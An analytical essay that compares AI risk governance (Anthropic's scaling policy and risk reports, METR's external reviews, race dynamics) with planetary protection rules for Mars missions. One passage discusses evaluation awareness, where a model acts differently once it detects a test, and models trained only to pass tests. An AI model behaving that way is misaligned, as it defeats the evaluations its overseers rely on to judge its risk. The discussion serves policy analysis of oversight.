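Both fields have few actors, but AI developers compete much more closely than space agencies do. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Cleaning a Mars lander makes it more expensive, but NASA never risked losing most of its income to a less careful space agency.

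The sums are also much larger. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise roughly $56 billion to $63 billion. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interpreted the original filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI. The six-week delay a month later suggests that this reading was too pessimistic, at least about short delays.

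Anthropic's reason for not promising more is that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. Murray, Davies and Eckman argued similarly in 1967 that clean American probes achieved little if Soviet ones were dirty. Sagan and his colleagues had a strong reply, that one person throwing a lighted match into the forest does not entitle everyone else to do the same.

That reply is weaker for AI, because one developer's caution may change what the others do. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe:

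| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All five continue | 9.6% |
| One stops and the others do not change | 7.8% |
| One stops, and each rival's risk rises to 2.5% as it takes over the market | 9.6% |
| One stops, and each rival's risk falls to 1.5% as it copies the precautions | 5.9% |

A rise of half a percentage point in each rival's risk cancels the benefit of stopping. Anthropic warns in its policy of something like the third row, where the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Amodei also believes in something like the fourth row, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says competitors have copied practices that helped Anthropic recruit. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The question hardly arose in the 1960s, because cleaner American probes gave the Soviet Union no reason to clean its own less thoroughly.

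Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. His group, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

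### What people measure and who can check it

Spore counts are a poor proxy for harm, but they have stayed comparable for 50 years. AI tests go out of date much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, while COSPAR took more than half a century to revise its rules about as many times.

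Some AI measurements are more directly tied to harm than a spore count is. For example, researchers can ask volunteers to attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task, with and without a model's help, and compare the results. Nobody can run such an experiment with microbes on Mars. The acceleration threshold is less directly tied to harm, because faster research injures nobody by itself. However, Anthropic worries that faster research would bring all the other dangers sooner.

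A more basic problem is that a model, unlike a spore in a laboratory test, may act differently if it detects that someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes.

The spore test has a weaker version of this problem, because repeated cleaning can favour microbes that the test misses. Similarly, developers who train a model until it passes a test may end up with one that has only learned to pass it. But engineers can find the missed microbes with other methods, such as DNA sequencing, and the microbes will not adjust to the new method during the test, whereas a capable model might. Anthropic's policy also warns that AI systems could come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, so the evidence itself might be suspect. The August risk report already includes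 Claude's review of one of its assessments.

Outsiders can see more of Anthropic's work than they ever could of Mars 2 and Mars 3. METR has also published conclusions that the company would not have chosen. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said that the company's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

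But Anthropic controls what the public learns. It had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR also has no power to stop anything. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision on a risk report.

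### Precedents that AI authors have used

People who write about AI rules seldom use planetary protection as a precedent. They more often use nuclear weapons. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, draws on existing international systems to design one for AI. He notes that some experts doubt whether the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is a good model, because the technologies are so different.

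Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024) uses the Outer Space Treaty as an example of Cold War rivals agreeing on limits. Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) examines a 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms. Asilomar has a lot in common with planetary protection. Scientists proposed limits on their own work before it had hurt anyone, and American officials relaxed the resulting rules within a few years as experiments continued without harm.

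Nuclear inspection is probably a more attractive model for AI than COSPAR's planetary protection rules, because inspectors can weigh uranium and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a legal right to send them. AI rules lack both advantages and are currently closer to COSPAR's, which have no inspectors and rely on a measurement only loosely connected to harm.

### Whether the precedent helps or misleads

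AI rules are only partly anticipatory. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, succeeding in a few cases. Families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides. These harms are far smaller than the catastrophes that the thresholds describe, but regulators can learn from reports of them how models fail and how people misuse them. Planetary protection has had almost no incidents to report, and its best-known one, involving the Surveyor 3 camera, probably happened because someone breathed on a sample.

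The stakes also differ. COSPAR describes protecting scientific investigation as essential to the search for life, and most of its rules serve that purpose. If those rules fail, biologists may lose the chance to study life on another world, whereas large numbers of people could die if the strictest AI rules fail. Unnecessary caution is also more harmful for AI, since a delay could postpone new medicines as well as profits.

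Planetary protection still helps us spot problems that arise whenever people set a limit without having seen the harm. One is the temptation to change a limit when someone is about to exceed it. NASA reclassified Curiosity after engineers opened the sterile box, and the Europa Clipper team revised its inputs after missing its target. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to do the same if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless. Anthropic's August report lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report. An update doesn't necessarily loosen a threshold, but outsiders could judge this more easily if developers settled their definitions before testing the models they apply to.

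Another problem is how to limit the total risk from many missions or many developers. COSPAR once limited the total chance of contaminating a planet, but dropped that limit in 1984. The American state laws cover each developer's models separately, and none caps the combined risk. Anthropic says the combined risk is what matters, but no company can limit it alone.

The precedent is most misleading when used as evidence that voluntary rules work. Space agencies followed COSPAR's policy for decades, but the most powerful agency had largely written it, the missions' own scientists benefited, and the cost was usually modest. *Planetary Protection in the New Space Era* describes how private and non-scientific missions are now testing that arrangement. Voluntary rules are already harder for AI developers to follow, because their caution mainly benefits other people and their shareholders may bear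 the cost. Fifty years of clean Mars landers are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would give up a lead worth billions of dollars.

Apollo is a closer parallel to AI than Mars missions are. Contamination could have harmed the public, the United States was in a race, and NASA, which wanted to fly, could block the regulators. When containment conflicted with the crew's safety and the schedule, NASA gave up strict containment and opened the capsule's hatch after splashdown.
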